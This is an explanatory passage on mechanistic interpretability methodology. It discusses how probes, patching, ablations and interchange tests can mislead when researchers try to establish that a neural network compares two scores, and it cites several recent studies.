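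Ahmad and colleagues tested how well weights predict the results of interventions. They measured how closely the direction one component writes to matches the direction a later component reads from. In four language models, this match had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the strength of the later component's response. The match did not predict whether the later component reinforced or opposed the signal, so weights alone were not enough to identify its role.

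### Why a switch at equal scores isn't enough

If the network switches to B exactly when the scores are equal, the switching point moves with A, and a delay makes no difference, then the network compares the scores. The comparison may still come from the architecture rather than from learned weights. For example, the two logits might be A and B, with ordinary code picking the larger. In another network, trained weights might compute the difference d = A − B, and the logits would be d and −d.

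| Scores | Logits with separate scores | Logits with a learned difference |
|---|---|---|
| A = 3, B = 2 | 3 and 2 | 1 and −1 |
| A = 3, B = 3.5 | 3 and 3.5 | −0.5 and 0.5 |

Both networks switch when B passes 3. The experimenter can tell them apart by raising B while holding d at its original value of 1. The second network then keeps choosing A, because B can affect the choice only through d. The first network has no such value to hold fixed. Hindupur and colleagues used the same kind of test when they held Qwen's twelve comparison neurons at their original values.

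If A's internal value falls when B rises, the cause may be a built-in operation, such as dividing a vector by its length. A vector with entries of 3 for A and 2 for B has a length of about 3.6, so A's entry becomes about 0.83 after the division. Raising B to 3.5 increases the length to about 4.6 and lowers A's entry to about 0.65, although no trained weight connects the two. Holding the divisor fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did for entropy neurons, removes this effect.

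An output softmax is weak evidence of a learned comparison for similar reasons. Raising one probability lowers the others, no matter how the network produced the logits. For example, a network that directly maps its input to a logit of 5 for A and 0 for B gives A a probability of 0.993 without using the scores.

Sharp attention is also hard to interpret. The copying head in Qwen, for example, has sharp attention but doesn't select the larger number. A head that gives a high attention score to any option above 2.5 would also focus on A in the example, even though it applies a threshold instead of comparing the options. Attention weights also don't show how much each option contributes to the output. A weight of 0.99 on a value of 0.01 adds about 0.01, while a weight of 0.01 on a value of 10 adds 0.1. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*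 that attention patterns can often mislead and that a single head can have several roles.

### Scores that the network doesn't use

Researchers often find internal scores with probes like those used on the Sokoban agent. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed this with synthetic tests in which probes accurately recovered properties the task didn't require.

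Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open language models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Probes identified the larger number with 93.5% to 98.9% accuracy, but the models' answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always gave the second number. Mistral's answers were right 50% of the time, although its probe was right 96.4% of the time. These two models resemble the direct mapping in the example, since a probe can read which number is larger but the answer depends on position.

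The prompts differed slightly, because only those used for answering included a worked example. Yuchi and colleagues think Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B superficially imitated that example. The comparison that the probes could read may still be useful after further training. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models to improve the probe's accuracy as well as the answers, six of the seven did better than with ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers did not change the internal comparison while a model was answering, so they couldn't show how much the answers depended on it.

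A linear probe can perform a comparison that the network may never make. If the network stores A and B along separate directions, the probe can learn during its own training to subtract one from the other and identify the larger. Its accuracy is then evidence that the network stores both scores, but not that it compares them.

Probes with many inputs and few examples can also fit almost anything. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) fitted a probe with 4,096 inputs to only 26 numbers, and the fit was perfect at every layer. Cacioli then pushed activations along the probe's direction at four strengths and compared the effect with that of ten random directions. The probe's direction had 4.1 times the effect of the random ones in early layers, but only 1.2 times in later layers, where the representation of number size was clearest.

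### Interventions that create a different mechanism

Patching tests whether the network responds to a score, but the patch can put the network in a state that never occurs on real inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this problem with a wide range of intervention methods. In the example, setting B's score to 3.5 might activate units that are normally inactive and happen to favour B. The network would then appear to compare the scores, although its normal mechanism doesn't.

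In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were silent on all the test prompts, so the models' answers did not change. After each intervention, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to see whether the result depended on them.

Distributed alignment search often found these pathways. In a task that required choosing between "he" and "she", pathways that pushed individual units outside their normal range supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of successful interventions. In a task about singular and plural verbs, the share ranged from 0.2% in one GPT-2 test to 76% in one Qwen test. Checking whether the patched activation looked normal did not help identify patches that relied on a hidden pathway in the pronoun task, because the successful ones tended to be closer to normal activations than other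 successful patches.

Liu and Chen got better results by looking further downstream, where they forced neurons to stay within the ranges they have on real inputs with the same answer and measured how much of the effect disappeared. In models without the added pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on activity outside those ranges. One exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. For singular and plural verbs, about 30% of its successes depended on such activity when it excluded one or four main directions.

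The low rate for standard interventions is only partly reassuring, because the test can miss unusual combinations of normal values. It caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases in which individual units left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

Experimenters can reduce the risk by using values from real inputs. For example, when Hindupur and colleagues varied the two numbers in Qwen, they set each number's internal value to its average on real prompts with similar numbers. The combination of two realistic values can still be unusual.

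### Backup components and counterweights

An ablation can also miss a comparison, because a parallel component may do the same job or other components may compensate for the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that removing one attention layer from a language model caused another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation across several models, but it was incomplete and varied from case to case.

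Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation comes from what they call counterweights, rather than from backup components that switch on when needed. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The counterweights were later components that normally opposed this signal. When the signal weakened, their opposition weakened in proportion.

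Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, of which 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Their responses followed roughly straight lines between doses of −1 and +1, with no sudden switch. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at doses left out of the fit. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the heads that handle repeated names in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

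A counterweight to A can easily look like a losing rival that represents B, because both change when an experimenter weakens the signal for A. The rival becomes more active because A inhibits it less, and the counterweight stops opposing A. Changing B's score while holding A fixed can separate them, since the rival should respond and the counterweight should not.

### More than one explanation can fit

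Even a perfect result on an interchange test may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One correct algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 and then excludes the case where both are. Another correct algorithm checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

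The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so Méloux and colleagues could search it almost exhaustively. They found 85 subnetworks that solved the task perfectly by themselves. On average, each could be interpreted as a series of logic gates in about 536 ways consistent with its activations. They also tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

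Larger networks had more possible explanations, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. These networks were far smaller than language models, but the problem may persist in larger ones. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid subnetworks.

The problem gets worse if the researcher can use any function, however complicated, to translate activations into the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network then matches any algorithm. The translation can perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Restricting the translation to linear functions helps, but a linear function can also add a comparison, as the probe that subtracts B from A shows.

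In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tried to identify when networks share an algorithm without first describing that algorithm. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting. They turned each program into 100 different transformers, so they knew which algorithm each network used, as with the compiled maximum program.

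Sun and Toneva then measured whether networks with the same algorithm had more similar internal representations than networks with different algorithms. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher values mean the representations are harder to tell apart, the average was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Comparing the networks' answers would not have distinguished the algorithms, because all the networks were at least 96% accurate. A similar test could check whether an unfamiliar network is more like known comparison networks or known threshold networks.

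A test can rule out one explanation without showing which of the others is right. If raising A from 3 to 4 also moves the switching point for B from 3 to 4, a fixed threshold can't explain the choice, even if several different circuits could be doing the subtraction.
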